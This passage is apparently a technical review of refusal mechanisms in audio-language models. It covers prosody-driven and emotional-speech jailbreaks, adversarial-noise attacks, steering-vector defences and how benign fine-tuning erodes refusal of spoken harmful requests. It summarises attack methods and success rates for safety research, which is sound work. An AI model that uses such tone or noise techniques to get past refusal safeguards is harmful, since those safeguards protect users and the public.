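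The extent of self-rectification also varies with the model's estimate of how harmful an input is. Guo and colleagues' method, ReGap, uses this extent to set the strength of the correction for each input, without further training. Adjusting the strength matters because drift may carry useful information as well as interfere with refusal. That may be why Qwen2.5-Omni reasoned less accurately after Hsu and colleagues adjusted its speech activations to match text. Guo and colleagues report that ReGap improves safety without a similar loss in general ability.

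ReGap's tests covered audio as well as images, including AudioJailBench, a benchmark of audio attacks, and MMAU, which tests general audio understanding. But the main findings about drift and separability describe non-text inputs as a whole, so they do not establish how much separation ordinary spoken requests lose.

### A shorter refusal vector in the middle layers

A refusal signal can also shrink without any displacement. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues studied omni-modal models, which accept text, images, video and audio. Their dataset, AdvBench-Omni, separates a request's meaning from its modality. They found that the refusal vector becomes shorter in the middle layers, which they call mid-layer dissolution, and they connect this with the models' unsafe answers.

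The vector here is the difference h − b before it is scaled to length one. If this difference is (4, 3) for text and (2, 1.5) for speech, scaling gives both the direction (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 1. Comparing only directions would therefore miss that the speech vector is half as long.

If speech has this effect, its location in the middle layers is a problem because refusal in Qwen2.5-Omni depends most on those layers. But a shorter vector does not always mean a weaker signal. If the spread of activations across individual requests also halves, harmful and harmless requests remain just as easy to tell apart. If every part of an activation shrinks by the same proportion, the next layer's rescaling restores the refusal component.

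Wang, Li and colleagues also looked for a direction common to the different kinds of input. They extracted it with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors. To apply it here, one can write the refusal vector for each modality as a row of a matrix R and factor the matrix:

R = U Σ Vᵀ

The first column of V is the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of the squared projections, Σ (rᵢ · v)², which makes it the single direction that best represents all the rows. If one row is much longer than the others, v will lie close to it, so researchers may want to scale the rows to equal length first.

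Foo and Lee's directions for text and speech, which have a cosine of 0.76, are a simple example. If both are scaled to length one, the first SVD direction, v, lies halfway between them, has a cosine of about 0.94 with each, and accounts for 88% of their combined squared length. SVD would produce a first direction even if the two were at right angles, but it would then account for only half. The existence of such a vector is therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism. Better tests are how much of each refusal vector it captures and whether adding it changes behaviour.

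Wang, Li and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour with OmniSteer, which uses small trained adapters to set how strongly the common vector is applied to each input. Applying it at a fixed strength would push the models towards refusal as much on harmless requests as on harmful ones. OmniSteer raised the models' refusal rate on harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2% and left their general abilities largely intact.

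That increase combines different kinds of input, so it does not show how much steering helped with speech. OmniSteer's tests included two audio sets, on which refusal rates with steering reached 97.5% and 96.7%. Those rates would be more informative next to the rates without steering, because some omni-modal models already refuse nearly all plain spoken requests.

### The same words in a different tone

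Modality drift is a difference between speech and text, but refusal signals might also vary between recordings of the same request. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, a July 2026 study of Qwen2-Audio, Qian and Li kept the words of harmful requests fixed and varied their prosody (pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality). A commercial speech synthesiser read each request in six ways, and 95 requests remained after quality checks.

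The researchers measured average projections onto a refusal direction at layer 14, using a separate set of 200 examples. The table shows these averages alongside how many of the 95 main requests drew a harmful answer in a single attempt.

| Delivery | Average projection at layer 14 | Harmful answers (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.42 | 4 |
| Fast | −0.18 | 32 |
| Commanding | −0.24 | 29 |
| Panicked | −0.31 | 38 |

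Angry and whispered versions drew 35 and 28 harmful answers, respectively. The neutral delivery differs clearly from the others on both measures, which is consistent with a weaker refusal signal leading to more harmful answers. The two measures match imperfectly among the other three, since commanding speech had a lower projection than fast speech but drew slightly fewer harmful answers.

Qian and Li used a male voice for the commanding delivery because their usual female voice could not go low enough. The commanding delivery's projection of −0.24 may therefore reflect the speaker as much as the tone. The other deliveries all used the same voice, but they differed from one another in several features at once. Panicked speech, for example, had more than twice the pitch variation of neutral speech and was faster, at 185 words a minute compared with 150.

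These projections cannot show whether tone shifts the refusal signal or reduces the separation between harmful and harmless requests. Distinguishing the two would require averages for harmless requests in the same voices. Qian and Li also do not say whether their direction comes from typed or spoken prompts, so their result does not specifically test directions learned from text.

Two further results are consistent with the projections. In emotional speech, the cosine similarity between activations and the "refusal centroid", an average that represents refusal, fell from 0.92 to 0.65. Qian and Li then searched for the attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) that best combined sensitivity to tone with the ability to separate harmful from refusal-related activations. When they restored benign activations in that head, harmful answers became less frequent on examples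 held out from the search, while random replacements had little effect. They give no rates for these interventions.

Qian and Li call the whole analysis exploratory and "hypothesis-generating". They mention unfamiliar input, changes in attention and an empathetic response to distress as alternative explanations. Requests about self-harm had the highest success rate, with 10 of 15 drawing a harmful answer in at least one of the six deliveries. This is consistent with the model treating a distressed voice as a call for immediate help, but 15 requests are too few to establish that.

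The comparison of emotional wording with emotional sound also needs caution. Emotional wording in a flat voice drew 11 harmful answers, while neutral wording in emotional voices drew 44. But 44 is also the number of requests that succeeded in at least one of the six deliveries, so the emotional audio may have had more attempts. Single deliveries are a fairer comparison, and they still drew more harmful answers than emotional wording did, between 28 and 38.

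The effect also appeared with human speech. Three people recorded 20 of the prompts, and Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 25 of their 60 panicked recordings. GPT-4o was much less vulnerable. It answered 15 of the 95 requests (about 16%) harmfully in at least one of six deliveries, compared with about 2% for a single neutral recording.

### Little effect of emotion in a larger test

Another study of the same model found that emotion had almost no effect on harmful answers. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a synthesiser read 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions, each at three levels of intensity, while keeping the speaker's characteristics fixed. At least three annotators had to agree on the emotion and intensity of each emotional clip; otherwise the researchers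 made a new recording. The final set has 8,320 clips.

Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 1.54% of neutral clips. Across the emotions, the rate ranged from 1.15% for anger to 2.76% for sadness. For fear, the closest match to Qian and Li's panicked delivery, it was 1.47%, or about 23 of 1,560 clips. Even if all 23 were among the 520 clips with the most intense fear, the rate for those clips would be 4.4%, compared with 40% for panic in Qian and Li's test.

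The two studies differ in their synthesisers, judges and choice of requests, and Feng and colleagues also added a written instruction to respond to the speech. Self-harm requests alone cannot explain the disagreement, because 34 of Qian and Li's 80 other requests still succeeded in at least one delivery. The panicked voice may have had some acoustic feature that ordinary fearful speech lacks, or the written instruction may have changed how the model treated the recording. Until someone runs both sets of clips under the same conditions, the layer-14 projections are better evidence about those voices than about emotional speech in general.

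Other models responded differently in Feng and colleagues' test. Qwen2.5-Omni, the model used for most of the evidence on refusal directions, gave unsafe answers to no more than 0.38% of clips in any emotion. MiniCPM-o's unsafe rate rose from 3.27% for neutral speech to 8.01% for angry speech, and to 16.92% for the angriest clips. The most dangerous emotion varied by model, and stronger emotion did not consistently raise the unsafe rate. Medium intensity produced the highest unsafe rate in five of the ten models, but some of these differences were small. Qwen2-Audio, for example, gave 18 unsafe answers out of 520 to sad speech at medium intensity, compared with 12 at low intensity and 13 at high.

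Emotion can also make refusals more common. Qwen2-Audio responded without a recognised refusal phrase to 6.92% of neutral clips but only 2.95% of angry ones. In text models, *EmoRSS* (2026) addresses emotion-triggered refusals of legitimate requests and measures how activations move along a refusal direction. Emotional language and an emotional voice may have different effects, so it would be premature to conclude that emotion generally weakens the refusal signal.

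Researchers have paid less attention to how accent affects activations. Feng and colleagues did not vary accent, and Qian and Li varied it only incidentally, in their small set of human recordings. The varied speech in *VoxSafeBench* included different accents and barely changed refusal rates, but the benchmark did not measure projections. Testing whether accent weakens the refusal signal would require projecting activations from harmful and harmless requests in each accent onto the same text-fitted direction.

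## Adding a refusal vector to spoken requests

If audio models answer harmful speech because the refusal signal is weak, a developer could try to strengthen it by steering. Foo and Lee showed that this can work in Qwen2.5-Omni, where adding their refusal direction to harmless speech sharply raised the refusal margin. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, released October 2025, presented at ICML 2026) seems to contradict this result. In its main tests, steering vectors computed from speech made two audio models much less safe. The researchers concluded that speech activations cannot support safety steering, and built their defence on a written refusal instead.

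### Three vectors for spoken requests

Lin and colleagues converted harmful questions from FigStep, a benchmark for models that read images, into speech. A language model rewrote each question as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, a question about faking a bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. The researchers used 100 pairs to compute the vectors and 250 for testing, and call the test set Figstep-audio. Each recording came with a written instruction to give detailed steps. Instructions of this kind made Qwen2-Audio less safe in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*.

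At every layer, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt. Let h be the average for harmful recordings and b the average for harmless ones. The first vector is safe minus harmful:

v₁ = b − h

The second uses only harmful recordings and subtracts the average for those the model answered from the average for those it refused:

v₂ = h(refused) − h(answered)

For the third, the model processes each harmful recording twice, once as before and once with the sentence "I cannot assist with that." appended to the written instruction. The vector is the average change that the sentence causes:

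v₃ = h(with refusal sentence) − h

The researchers call v₃ text-derived, but it comes from a mix of text and speech, because the harmful request is spoken in both runs. The text-fitted direction in Foo and Lee's transfer test is instead the difference between typed harmful and harmless prompts. The success of v₃ therefore cannot show that a direction fitted only to text carries over to speech.

The vector may represent an instruction to refuse more than it represents a judgement that the request is harmful. When Lin and colleagues computed it from harmless recordings, it still reduced the rate of harmful answers from 51.6% without steering to 27.6% on Qwen2-Audio, and from 15.6% to 6.8% on Kimi-Audio.

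### Removing the main components of harmless speech

A vector that encourages refusal may also make a model refuse harmless requests. To limit this, *SARSteer* applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations of the 100 harmless recordings. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, each at right angles to the others. The method keeps the top ten, writes them as the columns of a matrix U, and removes those components from v₃:

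v = v₃ − U Uᵀ v₃

If harmless requests varied mainly along the first of two axes, for example, a vector of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The model then adds one-tenth of the result to its activations at every layer as it generates the reply:

x′ = x + 0.1 v

Without the PCA step, the model gave harmful answers about as rarely as with it, but was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing anywhere from 5 to 45 components made little difference to the results.

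It is less clear why this step helps. As with drift correction, adding the same vector to every request cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so any selectivity must come from how the rest of the network responds. Lin and colleagues approximate the model's refusal score as w · x plus a constant, where x is the activation and w is the score's sensitivity to small changes in it. Adding 0.1v to the activation then changes the score by 0.1 (w · v). They argue that for harmless requests w lies almost entirely within the components removed from v, which would make the change close to zero. But PCA finds the directions in which harmless activations vary most, and these need not be the directions that affect refusal.

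The researchers also checked individual requests and found that the dot product of v with the activation was higher on average for harmful requests (−552) than for harmless ones (−651). This shows where the requests lie along v, but it doesn't settle the question because the argument depends on w, which they did not measure.

### Results on Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio

A language model judged whether each reply to a harmful question was harmful. To track unnecessary refusals as well, the researchers used a balanced refusal rate:

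balanced refusal rate = [1 + refusals of harmful requests − refusals of harmless requests] / 2

A model that refuses everything scores 50%, as does one that refuses nothing. The table shows both measures on Figstep-audio, in percent.

| Vector added | Qwen2-Audio: harmful answers | Qwen2-Audio: balanced refusal | Kimi-Audio: harmful answers | Kimi-Audio: balanced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.60 | 70.20 | 15.60 | 61.40 |
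| Safe minus harmful | 84.00 | 60.80 | 72.40 | 68.80 |
| Refused minus answered | 90.80 | 54.20 | 30.71 | 79.68 |
| SARSteer | 10.80 | 79.95 | 10.00 | 88.80 |

SARSteer was the only one of the three to reduce harmful answers on both models. Its result on Qwen2-Audio was stable across five random seeds, averaging 11.6% harmful answers. FSD, a written safety prompt, did almost as well, with 12.0% of harmful questions answered harmfully, but it raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmless questions from 21.6% to 63.6%.

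SARSteer does not always avoid this problem. On MiDashengLM, another open audio model, it reduced harmful answers from 12.8% to zero, but the balanced refusal rate fell from 57.2% to 53.2%. With SARSteer, the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions differed by only 6.4 percentage points.

The two measures can also conflict. With the first vector, Kimi-Audio's balanced rate of 68.8% means it refused at least 37.6% of harmful questions, yet the judge marked 72.4% of its replies to them as harmful. At least a tenth of those replies must therefore count as both refusals and harmful answers. The refusal measure looks for phrases such as "avoid" and "It's important to note", which can also appear in harmful answers. A human check of 500 replies found that the judge had wrongly marked 43 safe ones as harmful and missed only three harmful ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and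 went on to discuss the subject harmlessly, so the published rates of harmful answers are probably somewhat too high.

### The first vector points away from refusal

The first vector may have failed as a defence because of its sign. Safe minus harmful is the difference that defines the refusal direction r, with the sign reversed:

v₁ = b − h = −‖h − b‖ r

Adding v₁ therefore makes the model's activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one, so the model should be less likely to refuse. If refusal of spoken requests depends on r, harmful answers should become more common, as they did on Figstep-audio. The first result may show that the direction works but that the researchers moved activations the wrong way along it.

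Their tests on three newer models support this explanation. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of harmful answers on Figstep-audio, followed by the percentage of harmful questions refused. The second number is calculated from the published balanced rates and the refusal rates on harmless questions.

| Model | No steering | Safe minus harmful | Refused minus answered | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
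| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0 / 43.6 | 58.8 / 1.6 | 52.3 / 8.4 | 31.2 / 61.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2 / 91.6 | 62.8 / 31.2 | 15.2 / 48.8 | 5.2 / 89.6 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0 / 43.2 | 50.8 / 30.8 | 26.8 / 36.0 | 30.0 / 39.2 |

The safe-minus-harmful vector reduced refusals in all three models and nearly eliminated them in Qwen2.5-Omni. Noise alone would be unlikely to remove refusals so consistently, although Lin and colleagues describe the speech-derived vectors as noisy perturbations that fail to induce refusal. The vector also did little general damage. On a separate test of audio understanding, Qwen2-Audio's average score fell only from 7.43 to 7.32 out of 10, and Kimi-Audio's stayed about the same.

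On AJailBench, a set of deliberately distorted recordings, adding the first vector, v₁, lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 48.76% to 38.50%, although its sign predicts an increase. It also lowered the rate on Figstep-audio in the base version of Qwen2-Audio, from 62.8% to 45.6%. This second result is easier to reconcile with the sign explanation, because the base version has had no instruction training and may have little refusal behaviour to suppress. Subtracting v₁ instead of adding it would test the explanation directly, since the models should refuse more often if the sign is the problem.

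### The second vector remains unexplained

Adding the refused-minus-answered vector raised harmful answers on Qwen2-Audio from 51.6% to 90.8% and reduced refusals in all three newer models. A wrong sign cannot explain this failure, because the vector should already point towards refusal.

One possible reason is that the questions were grouped by whether the model refused or answered them. If it tended to refuse questions about violence and answer questions about fraud, v₂ would partly represent the difference between those subjects. The phrase search could also have put some harmful answers in the refused group. For models that refuse almost everything, the answered group may be too small. Qwen3-Omni refused about 92% of the harmful test questions, which suggests that it answered only about eight of the 100 questions used to compute its vector. Qwen2-Audio refused 62%, so a small answered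 group is a less convincing explanation for its much larger failure.

Voxtral is an exception, since the second vector lowered its harmful answers from 34.0% to 26.8%, a larger drop than with SARSteer. Its refusals fell as well, so the improvement must have come from other kinds of harmless reply. SARSteer lowered harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on Voxtral and 2 on Qwen3-Omni, or ten and five questions out of 250, and neither model refused more often with it.

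### Whether speech activations can support steering

Lin and colleagues attribute both failures to how the models represent speech. In their t-SNE plots of Qwen2-Audio, typed harmful and harmless questions overlap in early layers and separate later, while spoken ones are already separate in the early layers. They argue that this leaves no shared region through which steering could move a request, so speech activations "cannot serve as a feasible operating space".

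Adding a vector does not require the representations of harmful and harmless requests to overlap. Foo and Lee's recordings of the two were almost perfectly separable at every backbone layer they tested, and steering still changed the refusal margin.

The researchers support their explanation with Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), the similarity measure that Hsu and colleagues used. Its value for harmful and harmless questions was 0.67 in text and 0.06 in speech. But CKA doesn't measure the difference between the two groups' averages, and that difference is the first steering vector. A low value is therefore weak evidence about whether that vector can change refusal.

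The success of *SARSteer* is evidence against the broad conclusion, because the method adds its vector to the model's activations while the model processes speech. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the vector also comes from speech. A transcription vector computed from spoken examples reduced Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on LibriSpeech, a set of read English speech, from 4.18% to 3.75%. A random vector of the same length made transcription worse.

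Vectors computed from text alone can also affect how a model interprets sound. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used typed input to compute differences between labels, such as two spoken languages, then added each difference to selected neurons while the model processed a recording. This changed what Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 recognised, even when the difference was added only at the audio positions. It worked less consistently in DeSTA2.5, possibly because that model also receives a transcript, which still showed the original language.

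### How the test differs from Foo and Lee's

Once the sign is taken into account, the first vector's results agree with Foo and Lee's for Qwen2.5-Omni. Moving harmless speech towards the harmful average raised the refusal margin, and moving harmful speech towards the harmless average reduced refusals. Several other differences make the sizes of the effects hard to compare.

| | Foo and Lee's test | Safe minus harmful in SARSteer |
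|---|---|---|
| Vector | Harmful minus harmless | Harmless minus harmful |
| Requests steered | Harmless | Harmful |
| Layers | Layer 16 | Every layer |
| Strength | Full distance between the averages | One-tenth of the distance at each layer |
| Measure | Refusal margin at the first token | Judge's label for the whole reply |
| Harmful speech refused without steering | 100% | About 44% |

The lower strength may not mean a weaker intervention, because each layer passes on what earlier layers added, and 28 small changes can add up to more than one large one. The baselines differ partly because SARSteer's questions came with a written request for detailed steps, which may encourage an answer. As a control, Foo and Lee also added random directions to harmless speech, which barely changed the margin (−0.24).

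### Text vectors that improve spoken reasoning

A March 2026 study of reasoning provides a cleaner test of whether a vector computed from typed input can steer a model's response to speech. Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Hidden States*, tried to strengthen the effect of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They gave each model 100 typed maths problems, with and without a short reasoning cue, and averaged the difference at the last prompt token:

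v = average of [x(problem with cue) − x(problem)]

They then added a small multiple of v to the activations in the last few layers while the model answered spoken questions, and rescaled each one to its original length. For comparison, they computed a second vector from the same problems read aloud. The table shows the change in average accuracy over four spoken benchmarks, relative to prompting alone.

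| Model | Vector from text (points) | Vector from speech (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | +4.4 | +0.4 |

The average gain was 2.5 points with the text vector and 1.4 with the speech vector, but the speech vector did better on two of the four models. The text vector had a clearer advantage in how little data it needed. On Voxtral, about ten typed problems gave nearly the best result, while the speech vector kept improving until about 40. Ieong and colleagues suggest that models reason more consistently in text, which makes the direction easier to estimate.

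These gains are modest and uneven. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on college mathematics fell from 27.4% to 20.0% with the text vector, although its overall average rose. The researchers also chose the strength and number of layers separately for each model and type of vector, using a different spoken benchmark. Still, the study shows that a vector from typed input alone can help with speech, which SARSteer cannot establish because it used mixed input. The equivalent test for refusal would compute v₃ from typed harmful requests, with and without the refusal sentence, and add it while the model processes a spoken request.

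### Restoring activations or retraining them

Other defences change activations without adding a fixed refusal vector. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks that hide optimised noise in a spoken request. No attacks on Qwen2-Audio succeeded with clean recordings, but about 79% succeeded with altered ones. The defence finds the neurons most affected by the noise and replaces their activations with those from a clean version of the recording, which stopped up to 99% of attacks. Replacing the activations of 5% of the neurons in the language model worked well and left the usefulness of its replies essentially unchanged.

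Those safety tests used the original clean recordings, which a real defender would not have. Djanibekov and colleagues measured usefulness on denoised audio, so the safety and usefulness results come from different conditions. The method also relies on the model refusing the clean request, and would do little for a model that already answers it.

A fixed vector pushes harmful and harmless requests the same way, while training can push them in opposite directions. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, computed a vector from final-layer activations. They subtracted the average for harmless speech from the average for harmful speech accompanied by a written instruction to refuse. They kept only the coordinates that most increased the score of "I", the usual first token of a refusal. With s as the resulting vector, they fine-tuned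 the model towards these targets:

harmful request: x + s

harmless request: x − s

The training used 700 harmful questions and 700 similar but harmless counterparts, with a penalty on large changes to the model's weights. On spoken questions with a written instruction, the rate of harmful answers fell from 56.65% to 7.54% in Qwen-Audio, from 28.11% to 5.94% in Qwen2-Audio and from 10.0% to 2.06% in Qwen2.5-Omni. The rate also fell on typed questions in all three models. Refusals of harmless questions rose by only 0.88 percentage points on average. Because the vector combines harmful content with an explicit instruction to refuse, these results do not show which of the two made it effective.

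When Lin and colleagues repeated this training on Qwen2-Audio with only their 100 pairs, 52.4% of answers on Figstep-audio were harmful, about the same as the 51.6% without steering. They suggest that the main reason was their smaller training set, since Yang and colleagues had seven times as many pairs. A developer with only 100 pairs could still compute a SARSteer vector, which reduced harmful answers on the same model to 10.8%.

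## What later fine-tuning does to refusal of speech

Developers often fine-tune a finished audio model on new recordings, for example to improve how it handles an accent or a specialist subject. Fine-tuning a text model, even on harmless data, can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) tests whether this also happens to the refusals that audio models inherit from their text backbones.

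### Training only the backbone

Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Kimi-Audio-7B. Their main training set, SD-QA, contains 6,083 factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed, recorded by native speakers in 11 regional English accents. To measure refusal, they had Google's text-to-speech system read out the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and counted how many each model answered.

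The audio encoders stayed frozen during fine-tuning, which trained only small LoRA additions to the backbone's weights. A recording of a harmful request therefore produces the same encoder output before and after training, so any change in refusal must come from the backbone. If the encoder had also changed, a model might have stopped refusing because it could no longer recognize the words.

The models did not lose their general abilities. On the spoken version of BIG-Bench Hard, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 48.5% and Qwen2.5-Omni's rose from 59.5% to 60.2%.

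### The same questions as audio and as text

Roh and colleagues also trained Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on written transcripts of the same questions. They left out Kimi-Audio because its public training code requires audio. The table shows the percentage of harmful spoken requests that each model answered after training on a quarter of SD-QA.

| Model | Before training | After audio training | After text training |
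|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 20.19 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 9.42 | 16.35 |

Fine-tuning on audio made both Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni less safe. Fine-tuning on text made Audio Flamingo 3 safer, cutting its harmful answers from 40 to 11, but it made Qwen2.5-Omni even less safe than audio fine-tuning did. All the test requests were spoken, so the comparison does not show how fine-tuning affected refusal of typed requests.

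The training questions were a selected quarter of the set, not a random sample, so the percentages do not estimate the effect of a typical fine-tuning job. Other harmless data often had little effect. After training on two other question sets, Qwen2.5-Omni answered no more than 1.54% of the AdvBench requests. Both models stayed within one percentage point of where they started after training on data that included written reasoning.

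Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Roh and colleagues tested a possible defence: training on the questions least similar to harmful requests. After training on a quarter, half and three-quarters of SD-QA chosen this way, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 5.19%, 9.62% and 1.73% of harmful requests, respectively. These rates differ by as much as the gap between audio and text training in the same model. The 18-point gap in Audio Flamingo 3 is harder to attribute to chance. The defence also worked better in that model, reducing harmful answers to between 2.31% and 3.27%.

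Background noise in the training recordings greatly changed how fine-tuning affected Kimi-Audio. Training on clean recordings raised its rate of harmful answers from 4.62% to 87.12%. Roh and colleagues also added noise to the training recordings, in a test they describe as exploratory. The rate was then 0.96% with café noise and 18.46% with traffic noise. The spoken words had not changed, so a developer could not predict the effect of a training set from its transcripts alone.

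Refusal remained strong in Audio Flamingo 3 after audio training. Its developers, Goel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), fine-tuned the entire model on 75,000 conversations about speech, sound and music. The resulting chat version scored 98.26% on spoken AdvBench requests.

### Whether the projector explains the difference

Roh and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two models to their front ends. In their account, Audio Flamingo 3's two-layer projector compresses speech into a narrow region of the backbone's input space, far from the typed text on which the backbone learned to refuse. Training on audio disrupts refusal in that region, but training on text does not. They argue that Qwen2.5-Omni passes the Whisper encoder's output to the backbone unmodified, so speech and text overlap in the input space and training on either can weaken refusal of speech.

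Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni have similar audio front ends. Goel and colleagues built Audio Flamingo 3's encoder from Whisper-large-v3. It produces 50 vectors of 1,280 numbers each second, which a pooling step reduces to 25 before the projector maps them into the input space of Qwen2.5-7B. In *Fusion Embedding*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) reused Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder in a search system. They describe it as also derived from Whisper-large-v3, with a projection from 1,280 numbers to 3,584 and about 25 vectors a second. The Qwen Team also trained the encoder further, according to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, so its output differs from Whisper's.

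"Compressing" cannot refer to the size of the vectors either. Both backbones are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so Audio Flamingo 3's projector must also make its vectors wider. The projector could still place different recordings unusually close together, but researchers would need to measure the activations to find out.

The models also differ in how their developers trained them and in how Roh and colleagues fine-tuned them. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was five times higher for Qwen2.5-Omni. With only two models, the effects of these differences cannot be separated from the projector's effect. Fine-tuning two audio models with the same backbone and training data but different projectors would test the projector's effect better.

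If the explanation is right, the projector may also determine how well refusal directions fitted on text work on speech, and these directions should work less well in Audio Flamingo 3 than in Qwen2.5-Omni. Foo and Lee did not run their transfer test on Audio Flamingo 3. The distance between speech and text would not by itself prevent transfer if the offset between them is constant.

The form of the training data also affects the safety of text models. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that their safety after fine-tuning on harmless data depends heavily on both the training language and the test language. Audio Flamingo 3's different responses to audio and text training may be another example of this effect.

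### The refusal signal in the late layers

To see what had changed inside the backbone, Roh and colleagues computed a refusal direction at each layer of the original models. They took the average activation at the last input token for harmful requests the model refused and subtracted the average for those it answered. After fine-tuning, they projected the activations for all 520 harmful requests onto these same directions and averaged the results. The table gives approximate values at layer 26, the second-to-last layer, for the same training runs.

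| Model | Before training | After audio training | After text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 186 | 34 | Close to 186 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 310 | 37 | 42 |

In Audio Flamingo 3, the projection fell when refusals became rarer. Training on three-quarters of the audio reduced it further, to about 8, and raised harmful answers to 32.12%. Projection and refusals match less closely in Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues say that text training suppressed this model's refusal signal more deeply than audio training did, but at this setting text training left a slightly higher projection (42 compared with 37) and still led to more harmful answers. Audio training reduced the projection by almost nine-tenths, but the model still refused more than 90% of the requests.

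The way the researchers fitted the direction may explain some of this. The original Qwen2.5-Omni refused 519 requests and answered one, so one of the two averages is a single activation. If activations vary around their true average with standard deviation σ, an average over n requests has a standard error of

σ / √n

This is σ for one request, 0.16σ for 40 and 0.09σ for 128, the number Arditi and colleagues used for each group. The Qwen2.5-Omni direction may therefore largely represent whatever was unusual about the one answered request. Audio Flamingo 3's direction is more reliable because it comes from 480 refusals and 40 answers. Roh and colleagues acknowledge the small groups but say the directions still clearly separate fine-tuned models with different rates of harmful answers. Fitting the direction on harmful and harmless recordings, as Foo and Lee did, would avoid the small groups.

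A lower projection can also have several causes. All requests may have shifted, or harmful and harmless requests may have become less separated, and the average for harmful requests alone cannot distinguish the two. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a study of text models, raises another possibility, that the refusal direction itself turns. Suppose harmless requests stay at (0, 0) while training moves the harmful average from (10, 0) to (2, 9.8). The projection onto the old direction, (1, 0), falls from 10 to 2, but the two groups are still about 10 apart along a new direction, about (0.2, 0.98).

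Layer 26 is so close to the output that the fall there could also be a result of the model's shift toward answering, rather than the cause of that shift. Adding the lost component back at layers 15 to 18 of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, where ablation had its largest effect in the original model, would test whether losing it causes the harmful answers.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful content but no longer refuse it. This is plausible, given Zhao and colleagues' evidence that text models represent harmfulness and refusal partly separately. But Roh and colleagues based their conclusion about detection on the frozen encoder and the models' stable reasoning scores. In their appendix on internal mechanisms, they measured only the refusal direction and did not probe for harmfulness.

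The frozen encoder is weak evidence because the model probably recognises harm mainly in the backbone, which fine-tuning changed. Foo and Lee's ablations at the projector also suggested this, and Roh and colleagues' own t-SNE plot of Whisper-large-v3's output shows harmful requests and harmless questions heavily mixed.

Studies of text models have tested more directly whether fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful instructions with answers. The models then complied with most harmful requests, but new probes still separated harmful from benign ones in the late layers, with AUROCs above 0.97. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used harmless training data, which is closer to the audio experiment. In Llama-3-8B, projections onto a harmfulness direction barely changed,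 while projections onto a compliance direction rose considerably. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained visibly separate in plots of the activations.

These results make it more likely that fine-tuned audio models can also recognize harmful requests without refusing them. They count against Roh and colleagues' claim that audio models differ from text models because fine-tuning a text model overwrites both its ability to recognize harmful requests and its ability to refuse them. The missing test for speech would be to fit one probe on harmful and harmless recordings before fine-tuning and another afterwards, then compare their AUROCs.

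### A written instruction restores refusal

Roh and colleagues found that a short system prompt, a written instruction placed before the user's request, could restore refusal. The prompt told the models to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests. They tested it on a version of each model that fine-tuning had made much less safe. Harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 24.42% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3, from 65.58% to zero in Kimi-Audio and from 30.09% to 0.58% in Qwen2.5-Omni. On SafetyBench, a broader set of 939 harmful requests, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni still answered about 6% with the prompt.

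This is better evidence of recognition than the frozen encoder, since a model needs to identify harmful requests to refuse them selectively. But these results cover only harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would also score zero. The safety prompt that Lin and colleagues tested on Qwen2-Audio stopped harmful requests nearly as well as steering did, but it nearly tripled refusals of harmless questions, to 63.6%. The fine-tuned models need to be tested on harmless questions too.

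The prompt also may not repair whatever fine-tuning changed, because an explicit instruction could produce refusals through a different mechanism. Comparing projections measured with and without the prompt would help to distinguish these two possibilities. The prompt's protection lasts only while it is in place, and anyone running an open model can leave it out.

### Refitting after an update

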